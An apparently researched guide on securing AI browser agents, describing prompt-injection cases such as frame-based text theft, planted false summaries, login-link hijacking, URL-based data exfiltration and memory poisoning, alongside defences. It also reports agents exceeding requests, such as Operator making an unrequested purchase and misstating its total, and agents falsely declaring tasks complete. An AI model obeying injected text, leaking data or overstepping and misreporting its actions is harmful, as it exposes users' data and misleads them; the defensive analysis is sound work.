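In the full attack on Atlas, the user asked for a summary of the attacker's page, which contained a frame from another site. The agent included the frame's text in its summary and entered the summary into a self-submitting form on the attacker's page. The attack also worked in the other direction, where a frame stole text from the page around it. That version is more worrying because most sensitive sites prevent other sites from displaying them in a frame, but many sites carry advertisements in frames. A read-only assistant that excludes frames would have blocked both versions, because it would have received text from only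 one of the two sites and could not have filled in the form.

A read-only assistant can still have access to most of what is open in the browser. Firefox AI Mode and Copilot in Edge both failed to type into pages. Firefox sent the model the outer page's text from a single tab, but Copilot could read every open tab, whatever site it came from, and was the only agent that did so without asking permission. A user with a stranger's page in one tab and a payslip in another exposed both to the same model.

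Roesner and Kohlbrenner stress that their results don't establish everything the agents could do, since a model may refuse an action that the software would have carried out. Firefox's visible prompt shows that code kept the frames out. The reason for Copilot's limits is less certain because the researchers had only its behaviour and its own statements as evidence. Atlas without Agent Mode sometimes included text from frames in early trials but not in the final tests, which suggests that the model's training or instructions kept it from doing so. A better injection might overcome such a limit. Someone testing a finished product can show that it has an ability but can rarely prove that it lacks one. The developer can settle the question by checking the list of tools and the text sent to the model.

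Gifts from Microsoft helped fund the research, and Edge was among the browsers the researchers judged safer. They published their test pages and prompts, so others can repeat the tests. They advise people to avoid agentic browsers for now. The University of Washington, where both researchers work, describes Firefox AI Mode as the least risky browser in the study and the most limited.

### What Edge and Firefox have added since

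These results went out of date quickly. Gemini gained the ability to type into pages during the study, and Edge and Firefox have since added tools.

*Copilot Cowork browser use* (Nopanen, August 2026) described a Microsoft agent that opens a hidden tab in Edge and uses websites there with the user's logins. The feature was off until a company's administrator enabled it. In November, Microsoft added Cowork to the sidebar of Edge for Business, where it can carry out a task across several pages. According to the Chinese news report *微软Edge浏览器彻底变身！微软把AI深度融入* (凤凰网, 2026), the feature is now generally available to customers with a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence. For those customers, the earlier finding that Edge's agent could not act is out of date.

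Firefox now has a second assistant, in an optional mode called Smart Window. Mozilla's *Get started with Smart Window* stated in September 2026 that this assistant could not click buttons, fill in forms or act independently. But it could search the web without being asked and close tabs on request. Mozilla's *Smart Window Privacy Notice* adds that it may open relevant pages from the user's history in the background and include their content in the prompt. Smart Window was therefore more than a read-only assistant. The older sidebar chatbots still cannot see the user's history or open tabs.

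Mozilla added form filling and website monitoring to Smart Window on 27 October 2026, according to *Firefox’s Smart Window gets form autofill and website monitoring* (Mendes, 2026). *Firefox can now fill out boring forms and monitor websites for you* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that the assistant fills in forms with information from the user's open tabs. This can move text from one site to another. Mozilla had said in its August 2026 announcement, *Smart Window*, that users would choose which tabs to share.

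A company that approves an assistant because it is read-only should check the assistant's abilities again after each major update. Firefox lets users block Smart Window altogether in its settings.

### False and slanted summaries

Restricting an assistant's tools cannot stop a web page from misleading the model. Trail of Bits planted false information in a note on the code-sharing site GitHub and in a PDF. After reading it, browser agents stated that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon, or recommended an invented company that supposedly made AI training 100 times cheaper. To hide the manipulation, the researchers instructed the agent to give a harmless description of something unrelated when the user asked for a summary of the document, so the user would have no reason to distrust its later answers.

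Trail of Bits did not name the products or report how often the attack worked. Newer models would probably resist this attack more often. But a page can mislead a reader without containing any instructions for the model. If a shop fills its product page with fake reviews, an accurate summary will repeat their claims. A summary of a contract can also mislead by leaving out a cancellation fee. Models make such errors without an attacker's help, and Mozilla warns that its assistant may produce false information.

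One partial remedy is to make the assistant quote the passage behind each important claim. Code can check that the passage appears word for word in the page text and highlight it for the user. This catches invented quotations and makes misread figures easier to spot, but it does not catch false statements on the page or omissions from the summary.

Bad advice can do serious damage because the user can still take every action that the developer blocked the assistant from taking. In Vardanyan's example, an assistant guides someone through Amazon's cloud platform but cannot change any settings. The user can, and could follow wrong advice to switch off a backup or make a private database public. The user should check the platform's own documentation before taking steps like these.

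### Poisoned memory

An assistant that remembers earlier chats can repeat a false claim long after the user has left the page it came from. Planting such a claim is called memory poisoning. Near the end of their tests, Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked Comet what it knew about Alice's favourite animals. It listed seven that it had gathered from past chats and from pages on different sites. A malicious page could have added an eighth by stating it, with no prompt injection.

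Roesner and Kohlbrenner give the example of a user who visits a fake bank website that displays a fraudster's phone number. The assistant may identify the page as fake at the time. Weeks later, the user asks for the bank's phone number, and the assistant gives the fraudster's because its memory no longer includes where the number came from. The researchers did not carry out this fraud, but they saw agents combine information from different sites. They also saw the agent in Atlas attribute a fact to the wrong page. Roesner thinks the mixing probably happens when agents revise and compress their memories.

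A poisoned memory can also contain an instruction, such as to post the user's bank number on the next visit to Reddit. A read-only assistant has no tool for posting, so it could not follow it. It could still give the user the fraudster's phone number in an answer.

The simplest protection is to start a new chat for each page and save nothing, though the user then has to repeat any preferences and background. If the assistant needs a memory, the software should store the source of each fact and show it with the answer, so the user can see, for example, that a bank's phone number came from an unfamiliar website.

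Smart Window can optionally keep memories about the user. The examples in Mozilla's *Memories in Smart Window* are mostly interests and habits, such as planning trips to Austin, and Mozilla filters out some sensitive topics, including finance. A forged phone number is therefore probably less likely to be stored than in an assistant that remembers general facts. But the memories can draw on ordinary browsing as well as chats, so a page might influence later recommendations even if the user never asked the assistant about it. Users can view and delete their memories.

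### A forged account number in the invoice

For the £480 invoice, the clerk's assistant should receive the visible text of one tab and a fixed request for the supplier, invoice number, items and total. If the invoice appears in an embedded document viewer, the developer has to include that frame, or the assistant will have almost nothing to summarise. Code should remove the surrounding menus and any list of other suppliers. The assistant should display its answer as plain text.

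None of these measures guarantees that the bank account number in a summary is correct. Suppose an invoice shows the supplier's real account, but hidden text gets past the filter and causes the model to put a fraudster's account in the summary. The clerk copies that number into the bank's website and sends £480 to the fraudster, even though the assistant never had access to the bank. The clerk could have caught the change by comparing the summary with the invoice.

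That comparison will not help if the whole invoice is forged, because the fraudster's number is on the invoice and the summary repeats it accurately. The clerk could have made the same mistake without an assistant, although a tidy summary may make it easier to miss an odd email address or an unfamiliar letterhead.

The clerk can guard against both frauds by taking bank details only from the firm's own records. The assistant does not need these details, so code can delete anything that looks like an account number from the page text and the answer. British account numbers usually have eight digits, which makes most of them easy to find. The same rule could delete an eight-digit invoice number, so the developer may need to exempt that field. An attacker could get round the rule by writing the digits as words, but a clerk would probably find that strange.

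A new supplier will not be in the records, and an existing one may really have changed banks. In either case, the clerk should phone the supplier before paying, using a number from a signed contract or another source the firm has already checked. The number should not come from the invoice, which may be forged, or from the assistant, which may have taken it from an earlier forgery.

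## Letting the agent open pages without clicking or typing

A read-only assistant can summarise the clerk's invoice, but it cannot look up the supplier's current prices. The clerk needs a navigation-only agent for that. Opening a page sends a request to someone else's server, so this agent can leak private data and occasionally change something on a website.

### How an address can contain private data

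When someone searches a shop's website for printer paper, the search terms usually become part of the web address. An address can also carry private data, as in the image leak from a read-only assistant. With a navigation-only agent, injected text can make the agent open the attacker's address directly, without an image. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that servers commonly log the addresses browsers request. The attacker can then collect the data from those logs.

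Users are unlikely to notice stolen text leaving in a web address. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) points out that a user who approves a web search tool approves the whole tool and never sees the individual addresses it requests. Many interfaces shorten long addresses or show only a summary of what came back. Even a full address can look harmless, because the model can encode the stolen text and ordinary sites often put encoded strings in their addresses. A filter that blocked every such string would raise many false alarms.

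The injected text may look innocent too. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It reads like a colleague's routine follow-up about a restructuring but contains instructions for the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". The attack worked in half of the tests in which the user asked for research on that day's emails about new employees.

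### Requests that change something

*RFC 9110*, the 2022 standard for HTTP, calls a request method "safe" if it is essentially read-only. A safe request is not meant to change anything on the server, and reasonable use should cause no harm or loss of property. GET and three less common methods are safe in this sense, but POST is not.

The definition covers only what the browser requests, and the server may do more. For example, most servers log each GET request, and a click on an advertisement can charge the advertiser. *RFC 9110* does not hold the browser accountable for these additional effects, but if an agent deletes a record by opening a link, the record is still lost.

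The HTTP standard distinguishes safe methods, such as GET, which are meant only to retrieve data, partly so that search engines can visit every link on a site without breaking anything. It therefore requires site owners to make sure that a GET request to an address such as "page?do=delete" deletes nothing. Some owners ignore this. A search engine's crawler, the program that collects pages, rarely triggers a deletion because it has no account and doesn't receive the delete links shown to logged-in users. An agent that shares the user's cookies can open those links because the site treats it as the logged-in user.

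In 2026, OpenAI agents restricted to GET requests still posted thousands of messages on a public wiki because the wiki's old software also saved edits sent by GET, according to TNW's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting*.

Opening other addresses changes something by design. Some sites email a login link instead of asking for a password, and the link logs in whichever browser opens it. Links that confirm an email address or cancel a subscription often work similarly. Each link contains a secret code, so it works without a cookie.

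Blocking every HTTP method except the safe ones is still a good default for a navigation-only agent, since it prevents most orders, messages and form submissions. But some pages use POST to load their own content, and these will appear empty.

### How separate weaknesses combine into a leak

Trail of Bits divides an agentic browser into four trust zones: the agent's chat, the outside servers that run the model, the websites the user visits, and the wider internet. Each website counts as a separate zone of its own. Tools move data between these zones, and the company defines four classes of violation according to where the data goes:

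- INJECTION brings an outsider's text into the chat, for instance when the agent opens a web page or reads an attached PDF.
- CTX_IN, for "context in", brings the user's private data from a website into the chat.
- REV_CTX_IN, for "reverse context in", uses something in the chat to change the user's state on a website or in the browser, such as which account is logged in.
- CTX_OUT, for "context out", sends data from the chat to the wider internet in a request.

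INJECTION, CTX_IN and CTX_OUT closely match Willison's three conditions for data theft. REV_CTX_IN covers harm to the user's accounts and browser, which may not involve theft. The table shows what an attacker gains from each combination.

| Violations present | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | A false answer | The agent repeats a planted claim |
| INJECTION and CTX_OUT | A leak of whatever is already in the chat | The agent opens an address containing the user's name |
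| INJECTION, CTX_IN and CTX_OUT | A leak from the user's accounts | The agent reads a page on a logged-in site and sends a detail from it to an outsider |
| INJECTION and REV_CTX_IN | A changed login or browsing history | The agent logs the user into the attacker's account |

A tool for opening pages is enough by itself for the second row. The first page it opens can contain the prompt injection, and the address of the next page can carry the data out. If the browser also sends the user's cookies, the same tool is enough for the third row.

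Trail of Bits carried out both kinds of leak. The theft from a logged-in site worked because the browsers reused the user's cookies for the agent's requests. In another test, the researchers sent an Instagram user a direct message containing an injection. When the user asked for a summary of the page or of the latest message, the agent collected contact names or pieces of other messages and sent them out. The attacker's text and the private messages were on the same site, so the agent did not need to visit another site to find private data.

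Web search could give an agent private data about the user. In one case, an agent searched for nearby restaurants, worked out the user's city from the results and opened a web address containing the city's name. Searches could also send private data to outsiders. The researchers had an agent combine private text with very rare search terms, which a site owner can monitor through Google's reporting tool, so the data reached an outsider even though the agent contacted only Google.

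In the login-link attack, a malicious page contained a prompt injection and a login link for an account that the attacker controlled. When the user asked for a summary, the agent opened the link and silently logged the user into that account. The attack stole nothing at that point, but the user might later enter private information into the account, believing it was their own.

Trail of Bits shows that these attacks are possible but gives no success rates, so it is unclear how often they would work against a current model. The company also warns that many agentic browsers use versions of Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security fixes. Once an agent opens a malicious page, the page may be able to exploit a known flaw in the browser, whatever the model does next. Developers can largely avoid this by updating promptly.

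### Site allowlists

The simplest control is an allowlist, a list of sites the agent may open, with code that refuses all others. OpenAI's *Web search* tool for developers accepts a list of up to 100 domains, and Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* has a similar setting. An allowlist blocks requests to an attacker's own server, which is the easiest place to send stolen data.

A permitted site may redirect the browser to one that is not on the list. OpenAI warns that if the software checks only the first address, an attacker can sometimes route a request through a trusted site to an untrusted one. The software therefore has to check every address, including each redirect, before the browser requests it. The list should also name exact hosts, because allowing every host under a domain would permit the leak through invented host names that Trail of Bits demonstrated.

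Even a perfectly enforced list of permitted sites leaves some ways for data to leak out. An attacker may be able to see which searches led to a page, as in the Google example, or may run an account on a permitted site that reports its visitors. Permitted sites can also contain injected text.

How much usefulness an agent loses under a fixed list of allowed sites depends on its job. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* argues that a list would remove much of the value of an agent that answers open questions, because that value comes from access to a wide range of sources. A firm that checks prices at the same six suppliers every month would hardly notice the restriction. Strict lists also produce frequent warnings, according to OpenAI, and people who see too many learn to click through them.

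### Reading saved copies

An agent can also read pages from a cache, a store of copies that the provider collected earlier. The website receives no request when the agent reads a copy, so an attacker cannot learn anything from the address, and reading the copy cannot log the user in or delete a record. Developers can choose cached pages in OpenAI's web search tool, but live access is the default.

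The cached copy may still contain an injection. A bigger drawback is that the copy may be out of date, or the page may not be in the cache at all. OpenAI calls this method offline search and describes it as a poor fit for work that requires current information, guaranteed access to a particular page or evidence that would satisfy an auditor. It works much better for a question about how a bill becomes law than for one about today's train times.

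### Checking the exact address

Another approach lets the agent visit almost any site but stops the model from composing its own addresses. OpenAI first tried a simple version, in which ChatGPT could only open addresses exactly as it received them. A researcher then got around this rule with a set of ready-made addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. The agent opened them without changes, but its choice of which to open revealed the stolen text one character at a time.

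In January 2026, OpenAI described a stricter check. Its crawler scans the public web without access to anyone's conversations and records the addresses it finds. Before the agent opens an address automatically, the software looks for an exact match in that record. An address the crawler has already found is much less likely to contain the user's private data. If there is no match, the software has the agent try another site or shows the user a warning.

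OpenAI calls the check Safe Url. It also applies the check to pages and bookmarks that the agent in Atlas opens, and to the searches and page visits of Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that compiles long reports. The user may see the information that would leave the chat and decide whether to send it. In most attacks OpenAI knows of, the model refuses before the check is needed.

Chrome likewise uses a fixed check to limit addresses written by the model to known public ones. Parker adds that a version of the model that vets the agent's actions must also judge a new site relevant, even when a page sends the browser there automatically. This relevance check may stop a visit to a public page unrelated to the user's request, but it relies on a model's judgement.

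Anthropic's fetch tool lets the model open an address only if the user supplied it or it appeared in an earlier search result or fetched page. This is weaker than OpenAI's check in one respect, because an attacker's page, once fetched, can list thousands of new addresses for the model to open. Under OpenAI's check, the crawler would have to find those addresses first. Anthropic acknowledges that some risk remains and suggests limiting the number of requests or turning the tool off.

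Even with these checks, the agent's choice of which address to open can reveal information. Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* notes that a fairly large blog probably already has 36 indexed addresses, enough to use one for each letter and digit. A bigger site could offer thousands.

If the agent can choose among *k* addresses and makes *n* requests, it can leak at most *n* × log₂ *k* bits through those choices, not counting the timing of the requests. With 1,000 addresses, two requests are enough to leak a six-digit one-time password. Leaking a 3,000-character email at one character per request would take 3,000 requests. A limit of ten requests would therefore protect long documents quite well but would hardly protect passwords.

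Embrace the Red, a security researcher's blog, suggests refusing repeat visits to the same address in one session, or serving a cached copy instead. An attacker would then need more addresses and more careful planning. Neither measure would prevent the two-request theft if the requests went to different pages.

A check also has to cover every route out of the system. Embrace the Red found that OpenAI had at first left its address protection out of ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps. In March 2026, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* described a hidden connection to the internet from the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. A single malicious prompt could use it to leak messages and uploaded files. This is a good reason not to give a navigation-only agent a tool for running code.

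Users will probably notice address checks most on pages that a crawler may not have found, such as new or obscure pages and those behind a login. A user who often needs such pages will face many warnings and may start to approve them without reading, a problem OpenAI wanted to avoid with allowlists.

### Logged-out and isolated sessions

The agent in Atlas works inside the user's own browser and, according to OpenAI, with the same context and data. Trail of Bits recommends giving the agent a separate browser or a small isolated one built for the purpose. With either, the agent cannot use or set the user's cookies, read or alter the browsing history, or reach other data that websites have stored in the user's browser.

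Running the agent in an isolated browser removes most of CTX_IN and REV_CTX_IN. If the agent opens the attacker's login link, the link logs the isolated browser into the attacker's account but does not affect the user's browser. The agent also cannot read a private message on Instagram, because the isolated browser is not logged in to Instagram.

Isolation does not protect text that is already in the chat. If the user pastes in a contract and the agent then opens a malicious page, the agent can still leak the contract in its next request. Opening an unsubscribe link that contains a secret code will still unsubscribe the user, since the link needs no cookie. Websites can estimate a visitor's location from the network connection, so the restaurant search might still reveal the user's city. On an office network, even a logged-out browser may be able to open internal pages that require no password,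 so the developer should block those separately.

While logged out, the agent can't do any task that requires an account. Trail of Bits suggests letting the user log in again inside the isolated browser when a task requires it. This takes extra time and puts that account at risk again, but the agent still can't access the user's other accounts.

### Stopping requests after content from several sites mixes

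For the longer term, Trail of Bits proposes a version of the same-origin policy for agents. The software keeps a list of every origin whose content has entered the chat. Each attached file counts as an origin of its own. The length of the list determines where the agent can send requests:

- If the list is empty, the agent may open any address.
- If the list has one origin, the agent may open addresses only at that origin.
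- If it has two or more, the agent may not send any requests, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model.

Search results contain text from many sites, and a search can leak data in its query. The agent may therefore search only while the list is empty.

Suppose a user attaches a payslip and shares a tab from a stranger's website. The list now has two origins, so the agent cannot send the payslip's contents anywhere, even if the stranger's page has full control of the model and the software doesn't recognise the injection.

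Trail of Bits calls the approach flexible, but the rule would prevent much of what people want from this tier. The agent cannot open a second shop's page after opening the first, or open any of the results after a search. To compare prices, a developer would have to start a new chat for each shop and collect the prices with ordinary code.

The rule also leaves two gaps. The user's own request has no origin, so if the attacker's page is the only one in the chat, the agent may send the text of the request to the attacker's site. And a stranger's message on Instagram has the same origin as the user's private messages. The rule would stop the agent from sending the private messages to an outside server, but it would still allow requests within Instagram. Trail of Bits lists the proposal among ideas that need further research and reports no test of it.

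### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode relies mainly on saved copies of pages and on turning tools off. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the setting in February for business, education and healthcare plans. OpenAI intended it for a small number of people at high risk, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and considered it unnecessary for most users. TNW's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports that the June rollout to personal accounts included free ones.

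According to the help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting restricts the following:

- Web browsing uses only cached pages, so search results may be old or missing.
- Agent mode and deep research are off.
- ChatGPT cannot retrieve images from the web and may not display images in ordinary answers.
- Users cannot give network access to code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editing workspace.
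- ChatGPT cannot download files for data analysis.

In Lockdown Mode, users can still upload files and images, generate images, share conversations and use memory. The setting does not affect whether OpenAI may train on their chats. It also does not change network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so someone who turns on Lockdown Mode to protect confidential code would have to restrict Codex separately.

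Apps that connect ChatGPT to outside services, such as email or file storage, follow different rules. On personal and small business accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to these services, and actions that write to them, where they conflict with its protections. ChatGPT's personal finance and shopping-agent features are unavailable. In workspaces that a company manages, Lockdown Mode does not disable every app automatically. An administrator decides which apps and actions to allow, with the help of OpenAI's ranking:

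| Action in a connected app | OpenAI's risk level | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or writing in an untrusted app | High | Administrators should enable only apps they trust |
| Writing in a trusted app where outsiders might see the result | High | An attacker might see the result |
| Writing in a trusted app where only trusted people can see the result | Medium | Riskier than reading, because it has a side effect |
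| Reading from a trusted app | Medium | Has no side effect, but can bring in private data |
| Searching an index managed by the administrator | Medium | May send fewer requests out, but can still expose private data |

OpenAI does not rate any of these actions as low risk. It ranks write actions by who can see the result, so the ranking reflects the risk of data theft, not the damage an action could do. Deleting a customer's record in a private database would count as medium risk. An administrator who also worries about deletions and payments has to judge those separately.

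OpenAI does not guarantee that Lockdown Mode will prevent all data theft. Data may still be stolen through apps an administrator has enabled, unexpected combinations of features, or new techniques. An injection in a cached page or an uploaded file can also still make an answer wrong. Users can turn the setting off for a single chat, so an attacker might use injected text to persuade them to do so.

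For people who leave Lockdown Mode off, OpenAI puts an "Elevated Risk" label on certain features that use the network. The label describes the danger but does not restrict the feature. OpenAI plans to remove the label from each feature once it considers the protections good enough for general use.

### Checking the supplier's price

Lockdown Mode would be a poor choice for the clerk's price check, because a cached page might show last month's price. The agent needs the live page, but only from one known supplier, so a strict allowlist blocks almost nothing it needs.

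The agent should run in an isolated, logged-out browser, in a new chat that contains only the product's name and the supplier's known address. Code should allow only GET requests to that host, refuse redirects to any other, and stop the agent after perhaps five pages. The invoice should stay out of the chat. Trail of Bits' proposed rule would also require this, because an attached invoice would count as the first origin and the agent could not then open the supplier's site.

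With these limits, an injection on the supplier's page can do little more than make the agent report a false price or send the product name back to the supplier, who already sells the product.

An honest mistake is more likely. The invoice works out at £12 a box. If the price page shows £10, the agent may report that the supplier has overcharged the firm by £80, when the page lists prices before value added tax. At the UK's standard rate of 20%, the tax on £400 is £80, the whole difference. The clerk should ask the agent for the price, the pack size and whether tax is included, and leave the arithmetic to ordinary code. The software should also save a dated copy of the page, in case the clerk has to dispute the charge after the price has changed.

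Some suppliers show trade prices only to logged-in customers, or hide quantity discounts behind a menu. The agent should report that it could not find the price, and the clerk can look it up in a minute or two. For a single invoice, that is better than giving the agent the firm's login. A firm with hundreds of invoices from the same supplier could ask for a price list as a file and compare the charges without a browser agent.

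## Letting the agent click and type

For the clerk's next step, the expense form, the agent has to be able to click and type. A developer can limit a navigation-only agent mostly by leaving tools out, but that isn't enough for an agent that clicks and types. The same click tool can turn a page or delete a customer's record, and a typing tool can enter a search term or write to the chief executive. The developer has to specify where the agent may click and type, and have code check the target every time.

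The check has to cover every way of operating a button, because a rule that applied only to the click tool would miss buttons activated from the keyboard. Besides clicking, Vardanyan's agent can press keys, drag items, choose from menus, upload files and accept dialogs. Vardanyan notes that when a click fails, agents often press Tab to reach a button and Enter to activate it.

*Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) points out that an otherwise correct action can also have an unwanted result if options on the page are already selected. For example, if a shop has ticked the box for delivery insurance in advance, an agent that presses "Place order" buys the insurance too. Code should therefore check the rest of the form as well as the button.

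### Typing only in search boxes

A research agent needs to click and type mainly to reach content behind search boxes and filters. The accessibility tree gives each element's role and label, so the developer can restrict the typing tool to elements the site marks as search boxes. On badly labelled sites, the developer can specify the search box by hand. The tool should submit the search itself, so that the agent doesn't need a general ability to press keys. The developer can then limit clicks to search results, page numbers and filters.

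The roles come from the site's own code, so a careless or malicious developer could mark a comment box as a search box. The rule therefore works best on a short list of known sites.

Many sites send search text letter by letter to offer suggestions, so private text can leak before the agent submits anything. The chat should therefore contain no private data, as in the price check.

This agent will get stuck on sites that ask visitors to choose a region, accept terms or create an account before searching. For a site the agent visits often, the developer can add a button to the list. On other sites, the user has to complete the step.

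### Filling in one form on one site

For data entry, code can open the form before the agent starts, so the agent needs no tools for opening web addresses or switching tabs. It gets a list of fields it may fill in and one button it may press. Code blocks any click that would take it to another page, except the page that confirms the save.

Code should also check the values, for example that an amount is a number below some limit and that a category comes from the firm's own list. If every value has a known field and the form never changes, ordinary code can fill in the form without a model. An agent is more useful when forms differ between suppliers or customers.

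Some forms save each entry as the user types, so typing alone can change a record. The developer can test for this by filling in a field, closing the tab and looking for the entry afterwards.

Vardanyan's product can fill in several fields with a single tool call. On a form with 28 fields, this reduced the number of calls from 38 to 10 and the time from about 245 seconds to 105. Grouping the fields is reasonable because most of them don't depend on each other. Clicking the save button should be a separate call, so that code can first check every field against its intended value.

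An agent confined to one form cannot look up a missing supplier code on another page. It should leave the field blank and tell the user, since an invented code may be harder to spot than an empty field.

### What a general interactive agent adds

A general interactive agent can look up the missing supplier code and deal with an unexpected screen.

An interactive agent can also move data between sites without anyone intending it. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes cases in which the agent does this without authorisation, even though both sites are harmless and the user's request is ordinary. For example, an agent with an email open in one tab might copy a home address from it into a form that doesn't require one.

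An attacker can get the agent to give away lasting access. *The Agent Clicks Approve*, published in October 2026, describes tests that placed a two-sentence note on a web page. In all 73 runs without a defence, the note led agents to approve access to the user's account or to register an outside address to receive its billing data, although no task had mentioned either action.

### Stale references and misread pages

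Agents that read the accessibility tree choose a button by its reference, such as "e5" in Playwright's to-do list, but the page may change before the click arrives. In Vardanyan's example, reference 10 belongs to a "Cancel" button in one outline of the page and to a "Delete" button in the next. An agent working from the old outline would delete something when it meant to cancel.

Vardanyan's remedy is to put a version number in every reference:

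1. The software labels the first outline version 1, so the "Cancel" button becomes 1:10.
2. The page changes. The software takes a new outline, version 2, in which the "Delete" button is 2:10.
3. The model, still relying on the old outline, asks to click 1:10.
4. Code sees that version 1 is out of date and refuses the click. The agent gets an error message and the new outline.

Giving every element a reference that the software never reuses would also prevent the mix-up, but the longer references would give the model more text to process in each outline. Vardanyan does not report how often stale references occur or how many wrong clicks the version numbers prevent.

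The remedy depends on the software detecting that the page has changed. If a button changes after the latest outline but before the click, the version numbers may still match. Code can reduce this risk by checking, immediately before the click, that the button's label still matches the one given to the model. An agent that clicks on coordinates in a screenshot has no reference to compare. If a banner loads late and pushes the page down, the click may land on a different button.

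Version numbers don't help when the model misreads the page. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), the reporter Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator to find a cheaper internet plan. Operator missed a minus sign and reported a plan at $13 a month, when the page offered one that cost $13 less than Fowler's $68 plan. It corrected itself when Fowler asked for the full price with taxes and fees.

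Unlabelled buttons cause similar trouble. Vardanyan found them even in well-known form builders, where they open date pickers and menus. A data-entry agent can avoid much of this trouble because someone can check the few buttons on its list beforehand. The developer of a general agent can at least have code read prices and dates directly from the page and compare them with the model's version.

### Submitting twice, or not at all

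Agents often treat something as saved when it isn't. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran 519 tasks twice on seven websites they hosted themselves (*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*). The second time, they introduced a problem that a competent user could overcome, such as a slow response, a hidden button or a false "Saved" message. They judged success by the records on the website's server, not by the agent's report.

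Six agents that read the page as text had a pass rate 22.9 percentage points lower on the altered sites. People's pass rate at the first attempt fell by 10 points on a sample of 140 tasks. In 75% of the agents' classified failures, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. Of the runs on altered sites that an agent declared finished, 54% to 85% had failed, depending on the agent. Runs with a false success message failed especially often, at a rate of 70%.

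Yin and colleagues chose these faults to cause trouble, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use of a working website. The models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, are no longer the newest. It is still a practical problem when an agent wrongly concludes that it has finished a task, because a user who finds no order may ask the agent to place it again.

An agent can also make the opposite error and repeat an action that already succeeded. If a shop's server records an order but fails to send the confirmation page, the agent may see an error and order again. Yin and colleagues also tested three agents that saw only screenshots, and two of them failed mostly by repeating the same action at least five times in a row. Repeated clicks are harmless if the button does nothing, but expensive if each one places an order.

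Vardanyan's instructions tell the agent never to retry the same action and to find a fundamentally different approach. This should prevent it from repeatedly clicking the same button, but it could still place a duplicate order by another route if the first one went through. The agent should check the list of orders or drafts for the original and retry only if it isn't there. A firm that controls the system can also attach a unique code to each submission so that the server ignores repeats.

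A developer who tests only for a confirmation page will miss errors such as duplicate records and changes to unrelated ones. The evaluator in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) detects them by comparing the final database with the correct one for each of 507 business tasks.

### Doing more than the user asked

Fowler also asked Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have ...". To search, Operator needed logins for grocery services, which also gave it access to the credit cards saved there. It first found eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, but that site had a $20 minimum order. Operator then bought a dozen for $13.19 on Instacart.

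Fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43. Fowler learned of the purchase from a credit card alert. Operator reported the purchase afterwards but gave the total as $19.68.

OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, dates the incident to 7 February 2025. Its entry is based on Fowler's article, so OpenAI's admission is better confirmation.

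Blocking the agent from using the purchase button would have prevented the Instacart order without interfering with Fowler's task, which was only to find a price. Restricting the agent to Mercato would also have prevented that order, but the agent might have bought eggs on Mercato if it could check out there.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often agents exceed a harmless request. Eleven models each attempted 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and code compared their changes with a list of those the user had authorised for each task. The models made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs. About half of those runs had an effect that someone outside the organisation could see.

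More than half of the runs with unauthorised changes involved ambiguous requests. In one such request, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two with that subject. The benchmark uses a strict standard that counts any change before a clarifying question as a violation, even if the agent guesses correctly. On the clear tasks, 4.1% of the runs that achieved the user's goal still included an unauthorised change.

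Unauthorised changes ranged from 5.5% of runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% with Qwen 3.5 Plus, although Qwen completed more of the tasks. Rates were higher when the target belonged to a series or thread (22.1%) than when it stood alone (9.4%). An invoice with a linked purchase order and expense claim is closer to the first case. These agents called email and calendar tools directly, so the figures don't include misplaced clicks.

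In browser tests by Yin and colleagues, agents sometimes made every required change but also changed something they should have left alone. The six text-reading agents did this in roughly 330 of 3,114 runs on altered sites, or 11%. Some of those sites contained decoys or phishing messages, so the agents were tricked into some of these errors.

ST-WebAgentBench tests whether web agents follow a company's rules while they work. The version that *HarmonyGuard* (2025) used has 235 tasks with rules about obtaining consent, staying within boundaries and carrying out instructions exactly. A rule might require a second person's authorisation for transactions above $5,000. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) reports that agents completed 24.3% of tasks, but only 15.0% without breaking a rule, so more than a third of the apparent successes broke one. The benchmark dates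 from 2024, and current agents would probably complete many more of its tasks, but it is harder to guess whether they would break fewer rules per success.

However, *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) examined the requests that agents sent during short tasks on single business platforms and found that unrequested changes were rare. According to the paper, such changes are likely to matter more in harder tasks, where one change can set off others. A narrow data-entry job is more like these short tasks than like Fowler's open-ended errand.

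### Asking the user first

With a confirmation step, the user can catch a wrong click, a duplicate order or an unrequested purchase, whatever the cause. The user may also know something the agent doesn't, such as that a colleague has already paid the bill.

Chrome's agent asks before it opens a sensitive site or signs in with a saved password, and tries to ask before a consequential action such as a payment. Parker adds that the sensitive sites come from a fixed list, which includes some sites with personal medical information, and that the model never sees the saved passwords.

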